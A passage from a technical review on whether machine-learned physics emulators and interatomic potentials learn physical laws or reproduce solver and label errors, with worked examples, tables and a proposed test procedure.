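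The same study shows why a low force error is weak evidence that a model has learned the law, even with clean labels. On clusters of copper atoms, a small neural network had the lowest force error of the three. But when Sandberg and colleagues varied the distance between two isolated atoms, the network failed to reproduce the atoms' strong repulsion at short range.

Evidence from large DFT datasets is also fairly reassuring about noise. Sahoo and colleagues trained models on loosely converged labels and were surprised to find that the models could predict more tightly converged forces. Kuryla and colleagues did not retrain any models on their corrected forces, so it is unclear how much the errors in ANI-1x or Transition1x have harmed models in use.

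### Test errors below the label error

For root-mean-square errors, the test error, the true error and the label error are related by

(test error)² = (true error)² + (label error)² − 2C,

where C is the average product of the model's error and the label's error. A model that gave the true forces would have a true error of zero and C equal to zero, so its test error would equal the label error. To score lower, a model needs a positive C, which means that it reproduces part of the labels' error.

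With the coarsest beryllium labels, for example, the model's test error of 379 was below the label error of 418, but its predictions still differed from the finest forces by 243. Solving the equation for C suggests that about a quarter of the label error carried over into the predictions. At level 2, where the test error exceeded the label error, the share was about 7 per cent.

The equation also limits how accurate a model can be. Its true error is at least the difference between the test error and the label error, and at most their sum. For a model with a test error of 10 meV/Å, and test labels as inaccurate as Kuryla and colleagues' samples, the ranges are:

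| Test labels | Possible true error |
|---|---|
| ANI-1x (larger basis set) | 23 to 43 meV/Å |
| AIMNet2 | 5 to 15 meV/Å |
| SPICE | 8 to 12 meV/Å |

A test error below the label error doesn't measure how close a model is to the physical law. On ANI-1x, reducing the test error from 33 to 10 would be evidence that the model was reproducing the quantum program's errors more closely.

Label errors matter less when the model's errors are much larger. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) tested models on molecules absent from training, and the errors were often ten times those on familiar molecules. For the general-purpose models tested without further training, they checked that using a different type of DFT calculation would change the labels by only about a fifth of the model error.

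### Corrected datasets and better tests

Recalculating the labels is the most direct remedy. In *Revised MD17 dataset (rMD17)*, Christensen and von Lilienfeld (2020) used very tight convergence and dense grids to recalculate the labels for 100,000 structures from MD17, a widely used set of small molecules. The four datasets that Kuryla and colleagues partly recalculated seem to have no corrected 2026 releases.

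Recent projects more often filter their labels. In OC25, Sahoo and colleagues removed training calculations with a net force above 1,000 meV/Å. Since the structures average 144 atoms, this limit still allows about 7 meV/Å per atom, well above Kuryla and colleagues' threshold. *Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential for the MoS₂/Sapphire System* (2026) applies the same limit along each axis. It also uses only the forces, not the energies, of 1,581 structures for training because their simulated cells had changed too much in volume for the basis set.

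*Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator* (2026) recommends generating test labels by the same method as the training data. With matched labels, the apparent force errors of five models fell by roughly 15 to 30 per cent. Using the same functional is fair, since a model can't be expected to predict the results of a functional it wasn't trained on. But if the test labels also repeat the loose tolerances or faulty shortcuts of the training data, a model scores better by reproducing the resulting errors. OC25 avoids this by keeping the same functional but using a tolerance 100 times tighter for the test labels.

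Agreement with experiment can't replace such a test, because errors from the functional and from the numerical settings may cancel. Beck and Marsalek (2026), in *More converged, less accurate?*, trained models of water on labels computed with a popular functional, revPBE0-D3, using both its usual numerical settings and much more accurate ones. The more accurate settings made the simulated water agree less well with experiment. A different functional, ωB97X-rV, agreed better than revPBE0-D3 when both used highly accurate settings. With revPBE0-D3, a model trained on the less accurate labels could predict real water better while being further from what the functional implies.

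## Physics foundation models trained on data from many solvers

Most of the networks described so far were trained on simulations of one kind of system, produced by one solver. A physics foundation model is a large network trained on simulations of many systems, often produced by different solvers. Its developers hope it can then predict systems it has not seen, either immediately or after some further training (fine-tuning).

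### The models and their training data

*Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2026) presents GPhyT, the General Physics Transformer, which predicts the next snapshot of a flow from four successive ones. It isn't given the equations, the constants or the time between snapshots, so it has to infer what it needs from the snapshots. It was trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations in seven datasets, which include shock waves, convection, flow around obstacles and water displacing air in a porous material.

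On held-out simulations of the kinds it was trained on, GPhyT's median squared error for one step was about a seventh of the next-best model's, so its typical error was about 2.6 times smaller. Wiesner and colleagues also tested it on systems missing from its training data, such as supersonic flow past an obstacle. Over 24 steps, it was the only model with a median normalized error below 1, the error a model would get by predicting the field's average everywhere. They conclude that such models can learn "generalizable physical principles rather than merely memorizing dataset-specific patterns", but write that none of the models they tested can replace a numerical solver.

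The tests on new systems are evidence against simple memorization. But they don't show whether GPhyT has learned its training solvers' errors, because the reference solutions are also simulations.

GPhyT also contains its own solver, an explicit Euler step that adds the network's output to the current state. Wiesner and colleagues call this output a time derivative, but as with the Euler model of the spring, it must differ from the true rate of change to fit the data perfectly. GPhyT's training snapshots are between one and eight stored frames apart. If a spring's exact states were 0.1 time units apart, the best-fitting rate would include a friction of 0.05, and if they were 0.8 apart, it would include 0.38. The network therefore has to output a different "derivative" for the same state depending on the spacing, so it is predicting the average rate of change over the interval.

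Walrus is larger, with 1.3 billion parameters. *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers trained Walrus on 19 physical scenarios from The Well, a public collection of simulations. Three of GPhyT's datasets also come from The Well, and Wiesner and colleagues generated the other four.

Readers cannot easily tell which solvers' errors these models could have learned. Wiesner and colleagues say they generated two of their own datasets with the engineering package COMSOL 6.3. Neither paper names the solvers behind the data from The Well, so a reader would have to look them up for each dataset. All of GPhyT's data are on a grid of 256 × 128 points, so the larger simulations had to be interpolated. This removes the finest detail, where truncation errors are usually largest, but numerical viscosity can still affect the larger features.

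### Averaging the errors or recognizing the source

Training on data from several solvers might help a network learn the physical law, because the solvers make different errors but approximate the same law. The network could instead learn to recognize which solver produced its input and reproduce that solver's errors.

Mohan and colleagues warn that mixing data from different solvers could harm foundation models. They note that two solvers can give solutions that look the same but differ in truncation error, and they compare this to an adversarial attack, in which changes too small for people to notice make a network fail. They did not test this, and they don't claim that a network would recognize which solver produced the data.

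The spring shows how averaging over solvers could cancel their opposite errors but not the errors they share. Suppose half the training data come from explicit Euler and half from implicit Euler, both with steps of 0.1. The current state doesn't show which solver produced the next one, so a network given only that state minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the two solvers' answers. Explicit Euler widens the swing by 0.5 per cent per step and implicit Euler narrows it by nearly the same amount, so the average has a growth rate of only 0.0001, compared with 0.0498 for explicit Euler. Both solvers give a frequency of 0.9967 instead of 1, and so does the average.

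Two solvers can also make different kinds of errors, neither shared nor opposite. Patel chose two solvers for the dye equation because one shrinks short waves and the other delays them. The table shows one step at a Courant number of 0.5 for a wave four grid cells long, starting at height 1. The last column gives the distance from the exact result, with height and position combined into one complex number.

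| Rule | Height | Delay (radians) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Upwind | 0.707 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 1.000 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| Average of the two solvers | 0.845 | 0.173 | 0.222 |

The average is about a quarter more accurate than either solver, but it both shrinks and delays the wave.

Richardson extrapolation, which Mohan and colleagues mention, combines inaccurate solutions better than averaging does. It estimates the truncation error by comparing solutions at different resolutions. For the spring, one explicit Euler step of 0.1 has an error of 0.0050. covering the same time with two steps of 0.05, then doubling that result and subtracting the coarser one, reduces the error to 0.0002, whereas a plain average only reduces it to 0.0037. Ordinary training on a mixture can't reproduce this, because extrapolation gives the coarser solution a negative weight,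 while training weights each solver by its share of the data, which can't be negative.

A network usually needs more than one snapshot to recognize the solver, and GPhyT and many similar models are given more than one. For the spring, two are enough. If the swing grew between them, the data come from explicit Euler, and if it shrank, they come from implicit Euler. A network that uses this clue can continue both kinds of data perfectly.

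The more the solvers disagree, the more training would favour recognising them. A network that averages the two Euler methods misses each target by about 0.5 per cent of the amplitude. This is less than the one per cent that Köhler gives as typical accuracy, so the network might never learn to tell them apart. For the four-cell wave, averaging misses each solver's target by 19 per cent of the wave's height, so distinguishing the solvers would reduce the error much more.

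In practice, the targets may rarely conflict. If each physical system in a collection comes from a single solver, the training data never contain two answers to the same problem, so the model has nothing to average and can learn each solver's errors as part of that system's physics. GPhyT's data include a partial exception, since convection between a hot and a cold plate appears both in The Well and in Wiesner and colleagues' own simulations. But only the latter contain obstacles, so the two sources are easy to tell apart.

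Some models have separate components for each data source. *PhysiX* (Nguyen, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 4.5 billion parameters trained on eight datasets from The Well. One shared encoder compresses all the data, but each dataset has its own decoder, which converts the model's output back into physical fields, and its own refinement network, which sharpens the result. Nguyen and colleagues chose separate decoders to improve accuracy and handle differences between the datasets. The design also lets the model store one solver's errors in components that no other dataset uses.

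### Evidence on mixed data

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether an emulator trained on data from several solvers averages their errors or recognizes which solver produced its input. Such a test would require training one emulator on several solvers' solutions to the same equation and measuring which solvers' errors it reproduces.

Patel's study comes closest, but it used a separate network for each solver. The difference between the networks' outputs was more than 99.8 per cent of the difference between the solvers. Just 25 exact examples removed nearly all of the learned upwind error, so later data can apparently override what a network learned from an earlier solver. Training on both kinds of data together could have a different effect.

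There is some indirect evidence from cosmology that networks can recognise which solver produced their data. Jo and colleagues' network could identify the simulation suite that produced a map until they penalised it for doing so. But those suites differ in more than their solvers, so this doesn't show that networks detect truncation error. The multi-fidelity study doesn't settle the question either, because its training mixtures included accurate examples.

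A small change to Patel's experiment could settle whether a network trained on the dye equation averages the solvers or identifies which one produced its input. Two networks would train on equal amounts of upwind and Crank–Nicolson data, one with a single snapshot as input and the other with two. A network that averages would shrink every four-cell wave to 0.845 of its height. If the two-snapshot network identifies the solver, it would shrink a wave to 0.707 of its height if the wave shrank between the two snapshots, and otherwise preserve its height.

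### A benchmark of five models

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five foundation-model architectures, including GPhyT but not Walrus, on eight kinds of dynamics, ranging from chemical patterns to waves and turbulent flow. For each architecture, they trained one version from scratch and fine-tuned three pretrained versions of different sizes. They repeated this for each of three training mixtures, one favouring simple cases, one favouring complex cases and one balancing the two.

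The 25 test conditions combined five levels of complexity, set mostly by the starting state, with five time spacings. Each simulation had 100 stored frames. The training data used every second frame for simple cases, every third for medium ones and every fourth for complex ones, so only three of the 25 conditions appeared in training. The tests added simpler and more complex cases, and sequences that used every frame or every fifth frame. With five prediction lengths, the tests produced 60,000 measurements.

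The table shows results for the balanced mixture over ten predicted frames. The last column divides each model's error by its own error in the training conditions before averaging.

| Test condition | Mean relative error | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combination of familiar settings | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| Unfamiliar complexity | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Unfamiliar time spacing | 0.428 | 4.75 |
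| Both unfamiliar | 0.419 | 4.75 |

The time spacing mattered most. The median ratio of error at unfamiliar spacings to error in the training conditions was 1.9. The average ratio, 4.75, overstates the typical effect because a few models with very small errors in the training conditions pull it up.

The usual remedies helped only in some cases. Switching from the simple mixture to the complex one reduced the error at unfamiliar spacings from 0.436 to 0.424. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dynamics. For GPhyT, it reduced the error on decaying turbulence by 20 per cent but increased it by 64 per cent on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population. The largest of the three pretrained sizes performed best in 23 of the 40 combinations.

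These failures point to dataset regularities more than to solver artifacts. Chu and colleagues generated the training and test data with the same family of solvers on a 64 × 64 grid. Skipping stored frames changes the time between the model's input frames but not the solver's own time step, so the solver's truncation error stays the same.

For the wave equation, for example, the models' errors were about nine times as large at unfamiliar time spacings between inputs as in the training conditions. A wave crosses 0.64 grid cells per stored frame. From one input to the next, it moved between 1.3 and 2.6 cells in training, and 0.64 or 3.2 cells at the unfamiliar spacings. The data contained little solver error to learn, because the solver represents each field as a sum of smooth waves, which is very accurate for this equation and these starting shapes.

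A model could also have learned the law but failed because it had to infer the spacing from five input frames and got it wrong. Giving the models the spacing as an input would distinguish these explanations.

Solver artifacts could have affected the pretrained versions, because their pretraining data came from other sources. But those data also differed in other ways, including the equations they covered, so a harmful effect of pretraining isn't evidence of a solver artifact. The versions trained from scratch were trained only on data from the benchmark's own solver, and they also did worse at spacings not in their training data. They may still have copied that solver's errors, which the benchmark can't detect because its reference solutions contain the same errors.

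### From simulations to measurements

Measurements provide a reference without truncation error. Mian and colleagues fine-tuned Walrus on simulations of water flowing past a cylinder, and then on measurements of the same kind of flow. In this flow, vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder. The data consisted of 92 pairs of simulated and measured runs, with Reynolds numbers from 1,800 to 12,000 (a higher number means a more turbulent flow). The measurements came from particle image velocimetry, which calculates velocity from the movement of tracer particles between photographs.

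Fine-tuning Walrus on the simulations first improved its predictions of the measured flow. Without any training on measurements, Walrus had an error of 3.90 over 64 steps, where predicting the average would score 1. Fine-tuning on the simulations reduced this to 0.77. After 100 epochs of training on measurements, the error was 0.32 with the simulation stage and 0.35 without it. Almost all of this remaining benefit was in the later steps.

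The fine-tuning also made the model much worse at tasks it had already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The table shows one-step errors on some of the original training datasets before and after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on the simulated cylinder.

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz staircase (waves) | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| Shallow water on a planet | 0.001 | 0.020 |
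| Sound in a maze | 0.039 | 0.405 |
| Magnetized fluid | 0.123 | 0.132 |

Training on measurements then raised the error on the simulated cylinder from 0.045 to 0.377. Including simulations as 1 per cent of the training data kept that error below 0.13. When simulations made up more than 60 per cent of the data, the model predicted the simulated flow better than it had before training on measurements, apparently without becoming less accurate on the measured flow.

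If Walrus had learned the laws of fluid motion independently of the datasets, one might expect fine-tuning on measurements of a flow to improve its predictions of the simulated version. Its error instead increased eightfold. This suggests that it hadn't learned them that way, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Fine-tuning can damage knowledge that a network had, and the two versions of the flow don't follow quite the same law because the simulation is two-dimensional, whereas real wakes at these Reynolds numbers are three-dimensional.

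The mixed training shows that one model can predict both the simulated and the measured versions well. The model may distinguish simulated from measured input and treat each differently, or it may have learned one rule that works for both. Mian and colleagues did not test which of these happens. They also ran each configuration only once, with one model and one kind of flow.

Walrus normally rescales each input by that input's own typical size. When Mian and colleagues kept this setting during fine-tuning, the model's prediction of the measured wake soon froze, with no vortices breaking away. Rescaling by the typical size across the whole dataset fixed this, so the failure came from the rescaling and had nothing to do with physical laws or solvers.

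### What measurements add and lack

Measurement errors can resemble solver errors. Suppose someone measures a frictionless spring every 0.1 units of time, with independent random errors of 5 per cent of the amplitude in position and velocity. A network trained to predict each measurement from the previous one will average out the random errors in its targets, but not those in its inputs. Because part of each input is noise that doesn't carry over to the next measurement, the best linear prediction shrinks the oscillation by 0.5 per cent per step. This gives a growth rate of −0.0499, almost exactly the false friction that implicit Euler would add to simulated data.

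Changing the time interval distinguishes false friction caused by noise from friction caused by implicit Euler. Doubling the interval between measurements to 0.2 halves the false friction from noise, because the same loss is spread over twice the time. Doubling the step of implicit Euler roughly doubles its friction.

Measurements are also incomplete. Mian and colleagues used only the two velocity components that the simulations and measurements shared. Two real flows can match in these components but differ in pressure or motion towards or away from the camera, and so develop differently. Experimenters may also not know about every disturbance in the incoming water.

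When a model trained on simulations fails on measurements, it is difficult to tell whether the solver is to blame. Walrus's error of 0.77 before it had trained on any measurements could reflect truncation error, the simulations' lack of a third dimension, measurement noise or unknown experimental conditions. Mian and colleagues removed one other difference by reducing the simulations to the resolution of the measurements. Isolating the truncation error would require repeating the two-dimensional simulations on a finer grid and fine-tuning the model on those as well.

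Agreement with measurements can also have more than one explanation. Mian and colleagues describe a study that fine-tuned Walrus on a few detailed simulations of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one. When the model was applied to laboratory data, it predicted mixing that grew at a rate within the range seen in experiments, while the rate in the simulations it had learned from was outside that range. The model may have learned something about mixing that holds in both settings. But its inputs came from the experiment, so the different starting conditions could also have changed the growth rate.

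## Tests that separate the law, the solver and the dataset

Mian and colleagues could not separate the several possible causes of Walrus's errors on the measured wake. In a system as simple as the spring, a researcher can change one cause at a time. It is worth checking first that the network is accurate enough to show a solver's error.

### Is the solver's error large enough to find?

Suppose the solver's rule differs from the law by δ, and the network's rule differs from the solver's by ε. The network's distance from the law is then between δ − ε and δ + ε. If ε is less than half of δ, the network must be closer to the solver than to the law. If ε is larger than δ, the network could be equally close to both.

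For the spring, δ is known for every solver and step size. The table gives the main error in the motion, either in the growth rate (which should be 0) or in the frequency (which should be 1).

| Solver | Main error | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Growth rate | +0.0498 | +0.0250 | 2 |
| Implicit Euler | Growth rate | −0.0498 | −0.0250 | 2 |
| Implicit midpoint | Frequency | −0.00083 | −0.00021 | 4 |
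| RK4 | Frequency | −8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | −5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 |

A network whose growth rate and frequency are accurate to 10⁻⁴ can easily show the error of either Euler method, but it is about 120 times too inaccurate to show RK4's at h = 0.1. A larger step helps because RK4's frequency error is about h⁴/120, which reaches 10⁻⁴ at a step of about 0.33, or 19 steps per swing. Longer runs don't help, because the network's frequency error accumulates as steadily as the solver's.

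The same limit applies when the solver is inside the model. In a worked example by Krishnapriyan and colleagues, a training error of 10⁻⁵ was enough to hide the RK4 term.

However, a network can reproduce part of a solver's error even when its own error is larger. The beryllium models did this at one level of precision, reproducing about 7 per cent of the label error. Averaging can reveal such a bias. If the network's other errors vary from state to state without a pattern, their average over 10,000 states is about 100 times smaller than a typical single error. So when ε is large, an ordinary error score can't settle the question, but a more specific measurement might.

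### Two solvers and two step sizes

The following procedure looks for the solver's error specifically. It uses the spring and networks that predict the state 0.1 time units ahead.

1. Choose one set of starting states and use it for every dataset.
2. Compute the state 0.1 later by explicit Euler, once with a single step of 0.1 and once with two steps of 0.05. Do the same with implicit Euler, and add a fifth dataset from the exact solution.
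3. Train the same kind of network on each dataset, several times from different random starting weights.
4. Compare every network with the exact solution, and convert the difference into a growth rate and a frequency.
5. Repeat everything with starting states from a different region, such as swings twice as wide.

The interval between input and target stays at 0.1, so only the solver's step changes. If the interval also varied, the networks would be learning different tasks.

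If the networks have learned their solvers' rules, more training should bring their growth rates closer to +0.0498 and +0.0250 for explicit Euler, and to −0.0498 and −0.0250 for implicit Euler. If they have learned the law, more training should bring the growth rates closer to zero for all the datasets.

When a network has learned a regularity of the dataset, its error hardly depends on the solver but changes with the training region. For example, networks trained only on swings of width 1 could learn the pull −x(x² + y²), which is four times too strong for swings of width 2. Networks trained only at width 2 could learn −x(x² + y²)/4, which is correct at width 2 but has a quarter of the correct strength at width 1.

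Euler's rule fits Euler data better than the law does, so training on those data won't push an unrestricted network toward the law, though a restricted network might still learn it. The model with a quadratic Hamiltonian, described earlier, can't represent the growth, so its growth rate would be zero on all five datasets. But its frequency would be too low by 0.0033 for a step of 0.1 and by 0.0008 for a step of 0.05. This fourfold drop when the step is halved shows that the frequency error comes from the solver, even though the energy is right. Explicit and implicit Euler would produce the same frequency error, so only a comparison with the exact solution would reveal it.

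For a nonlinear law such as the pendulum's, the solver's error varies from state to state, so a single growth rate can't describe it. One can instead calculate the solver's error at each state and find the multiple of it that best fits the network's deviation from the law. As with Patel's score for the dye equation, a multiple of 1 means the network has copied the whole error, and 0 means it has copied none. A multiple between 0 and 1 would be a sign of the superiority that Koehler and Thuerey found.

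Several errors can also be present at once. For example, Liu and colleagues added noise to their transformers' inputs during training, because this made long predictions more stable. If the noise in each coordinate of the spring's state is 2.2 per cent of the amplitude, the best linear prediction shrinks the swing slightly, which adds −0.010 to the growth rate. The results would then be:

| Dataset | Solver's error alone | With noisy inputs |
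|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler, step 0.1 | +0.0498 | +0.0398 |
| Explicit Euler, step 0.05 | +0.0250 | +0.0150 |
| Implicit Euler, step 0.1 | −0.0498 | −0.0598 |
| Implicit Euler, step 0.05 | −0.0250 | −0.0350 |
| Exact | 0 | −0.0100 |

The explicit Euler results now differ by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2, so the ratio alone would be misleading. But subtracting the result for exact data recovers the solver's error in every case, which is why the fifth dataset is included.

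In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) measure a network's susceptibility, which is its response to a small change in a parameter of its data distribution. They use susceptibilities to find the conditions under which an input feature is most informative, and to follow abilities such as collision detection as they emerge during training. Using the solver's step size as the parameter might show when in training a network begins to learn the solver's error.

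### Where the procedure breaks down

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If they grow by a factor of e per unit of time, a difference of one part in a million becomes as large as the system's range of values after about 14 units. Beyond that point, a network that has learned the law exactly except for rounding would be as far from the reference as one that has copied the solver. Comparing single steps still works, because a solver of order p with step size h has an error of order hᵖ⁺¹ per step, but the network must be accurate enough for an error that small to be detectable.

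When there is no reference solution, Richardson extrapolation can provide an estimate from the two step sizes. For the two explicit Euler datasets, it gives a growth rate of 0.0002, close to the true value of zero. The method assumes that halving the step halves the error, which fails when the steps are large. At steps of 1 and 0.5, explicit Euler's growth rates are 0.35 and 0.22, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2. The assumption is even less safe in galaxy simulations, where a finer resolution can change how the recipes for stars behave.

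When an equation is solved on a spatial grid, shrinking the time step alone can increase the solver's error. The upwind method's numerical viscosity for the dye equation, (h/2)(1 − C), is 0.0025 with a grid spacing h of 0.01 and a Courant number C of 0.5. Halving the time step reduces C to 0.25 and raises the viscosity to 0.00375. Halving the grid spacing as well restores C to 0.5 and lowers the viscosity to 0.00125. A researcher who varied only the time step would see the network's error grow as the step shrank, and might wrongly conclude that the solver was not responsible.

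The procedure also requires the program that generated the data. With only a downloaded dataset, one can guess the solver, run it from the stored states and check whether it reproduces the states that follow. If the solver adjusts its own step, one can tighten its tolerance instead of halving h.

### What the usual criteria can exclude

Researchers rarely run a test like this. They more often use one of six kinds of evidence to support the claim that a network has learned a law. The table assumes that the training and test data come from the same solver.

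| Evidence | What success can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | The exact law, but only if the error is well below the solver's | At ordinary accuracy, all three explanations |
| Accuracy from new starting states | Dataset regularities that fail at those states | Law or solver |
| A recovered equation | Law or solver, if the coefficients are accurate and the law is known | Regularities, if the data are too uniform |
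| A conserved quantity | Solvers that gain or lose energy | Symplectic solvers and some regularities |
| Internal encoding | Computations that need some other quantity | Rules that use nearly the same quantity |
| Transfer to new tasks | Regularities useful only for the original task | Law or solver |

A cross-solver test can supplement any of these tests because it uses test data from a different solver. The convergence test and the net-force check each detect only certain kinds of error.

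Tests on new starting states are probably the most common evidence after held-out accuracy. A network that passes them may still have learned the solver, because of the matching truncation errors that Mohan and colleagues described.

A recovered equation's terms can be compared directly with the law's, which makes this test look more conclusive, but several laws may fit the same data. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, formulas fitted by networks that output formulas approach a law consistent with the data. If several laws fit, different fits may approach different laws, though only ones that the method's penalty on the parameters prefers. The fits are guaranteed to approach a single law only if the data allow just one, and data from a spring swinging at one amplitude allow more than one.

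Even a unique answer may be wrong, because it may be the solver's modified equation. Thaler and colleagues point out that modified equations can be written in more than one way, because one can exchange time derivatives for space derivatives. For the dye with h = 0.01 and C = 0.5, one version has a viscosity of 0.005 and a u_tt term, while another has a viscosity of 0.0025 and no u_tt term. A regression that includes u_tt among its candidate terms could return either version, and a reader might mistake them for different physics.

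Conserved quantities are a natural test for a simulator, and *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), a student project at Yale, studies them. A related test looks for behaviour that the law forbids. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) lists the lack of a check on a law's invariants and forbidden behaviours as one of four gaps in current methods for examining networks. For example, the frictionless pendulum released at 135 degrees cannot go over the top. A network trained on the coarse Euler runs described at the beginning would fail this check, even with a perfect score on held-out Euler data.

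*LAWFUL* also requires a network to encode a quantity and to use it in its computation throughout the range in which the law holds. The framework addresses this requirement directly but only lays the groundwork for checking invariants. Its example is a transformer that turns motion-capture recordings into radar signals, where the law relates a moving body's speed to the Doppler shift of the radar's frequency.

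The strictest definition of a correct law comes from *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model experiments in a simulated world and reports the laws it has found. Graders are told to accept a reported law if it makes equivalent predictions across all the interventions the benchmark allows, and matching a few observed outcomes is not enough. Graders must also distinguish the law from "numerical guards", parts of the program that only keep the simulation from failing. For scenes with altered laws, they judge separately whether the model had enough evidence for its answer.

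The allowed interventions determine whether this definition separates the law from the solver. If the experimenter can't change the solver's step, the definition has to accept both the spring's true law advanced by Euler steps and the modified equation advanced exactly. If the experimenter can change the step, it accepts only one of them.

Kantamneni and colleagues, Krishnapriyan and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, who proposed these tests, all used exact or nearly exact data. Such data are a good choice for studying whether a network finds a law, but they contain no solver error large enough for a network to learn. The experiments therefore can't show how well the tests would detect learned solver error. The best-known test of transfer to new tasks has the same limitation.

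### The planetary orbits of Vafa and colleagues

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. The paper begins by comparing Kepler, who could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, with Newton, whose laws also explained other things, such as the force on each planet. Vafa and colleagues' criterion is that a model that has learned a law should use it when learning a new task from a few examples.

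They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The transformer, with 109 million parameters, received the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months and predicted the next position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

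Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small artificial datasets. The correct output in each was a simple function of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer used this state to generalize, it should have given similar outputs for orbits in similar states. It often did not, and it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

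They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system. The predictions were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they searched for a formula that described the predicted forces. Five samples gave five different formulas, three of which did not contain the distance. A simple comparison model that received the true state gave the correct inverse-square law every time.

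Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Its poor predictions support the weaker conclusion that it did not use Newton's law to generalize. The five formulas add less evidence, because a formula search applied to inaccurate predictions may return a different formula each time even if the network uses a single rule.

The comparison with the true state is also somewhat uneven, because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly. The transformer could hardly infer it from the positions, since a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, since only the distance changes along an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably,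 and the results were nearly the same.

Dividing positions into separate categories may also explain the failure, because the network had to learn which of the 7,000 intervals along each axis were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues examined the published network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit fell into four separate clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately will have difficulty with a law that depends on them, so the failure may be due more to the inputs than to transformers in general.

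The solver can't explain the failure. Vafa and colleagues found the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any chosen time. A program must solve this equation numerically, but it can solve it separately for each time, so errors don't build up from step to step. The researchers also left out the planets' pull on one another, a modelling choice that makes the ellipses exact.

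Rounding was probably the largest numerical error in the data. Each coordinate was rounded to the middle of an interval about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). For a planet 0.3 units from its sun, this can shift a coordinate by up to 2.4 per cent of that distance. A much smaller solver error would have been hard to see in the data even if there had been one.

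The study is therefore evidence about dataset regularities, not about solvers. Even passing all its force tests would not have shown that the transformer had learned the law rather than a solver. Leapfrog also uses Newton's force, so a transformer that had perfectly learned the rule of a coarse leapfrog solver could have passed them while predicting orbits with the solver's errors. More generally, the next state depends on the same current state under both the law and a one-step solver, so testing whether a network uses that state can't tell them apart.

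The test does offer a way to look beyond prediction, which Liu and colleagues call "necessary but not sufficient". They speculate that only a network that has found the underlying mechanism will predict situations very different from its training data. Their own ellipse-fitting networks were more accurate, so selecting by accuracy on familiar orbits would have picked the wrong network.

### When is a solver's equation close enough?

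One might reply that this distinction is too strict. Newton's law of gravitation is itself an approximation, and physicists still call it a law. If a solver's modified equation differs from the intended one by a millionth, a network that learns the modified equation has learned the law for any practical purpose.

This is reasonable, but "close" needs a number, a range of states and a length of time. Suppose the learned rate of change differs from the law's by at most δ for every state in some region. Let L be the largest factor by which the law's rate can change relative to a change in the state. A standard result says that two solutions with the same starting state differ after time t by at most

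(δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

as long as both stay in the region. This is often too pessimistic, since it allows for the fastest possible growth of errors. For the spring, the gap at first grows only in proportion to time, and we can calculate how long each solver's modified equation stays within 1 per cent of the amplitude at h = 0.1:

| Solver | Time within 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0.2 (two steps) |
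| Implicit midpoint | 12 (about two swings) |
| RK4 | 12,000 (about 1,900 swings) |

A definite claim would be that a network has learned the spring's law to within 1 per cent of the amplitude, for ten units of time and swings up to width 2. A network that had perfectly copied the midpoint rule or RK4 would satisfy this claim, but one that had copied explicit Euler would not, unless the step were about 0.002 or smaller. The claim is also easy to test, because the network only has to be compared with the exact solution.

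For a field, the range of states has to include how finely the field varies. For example, if the dye has a numerical viscosity of 0.0025 and no physical diffusion, a wave of length 1 loses about 9 per cent of its height in one unit of time, while a wave of length 0.1 almost disappears. We can therefore infer little about the error on short waves from a bound established on long ones.

A small error in a coefficient can cause a large error in the solution. Mohan and colleagues warn that a network which absorbs numerical viscosity can make a well-behaved equation ill-posed, so that tiny disturbances grow without limit. In their Burgers equation, a model that used a backward difference and learned from exact data would need a viscosity of −0.033 where u = 2, when the true value is 0.03. The model could still predict smooth flow well with the same backward difference. With a more accurate scheme,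 the negative viscosity would amplify ripples, and halving a ripple's wavelength would make it grow four times as fast. The learned equation would then have no useful error bound, although its coefficient is off by only 0.063.
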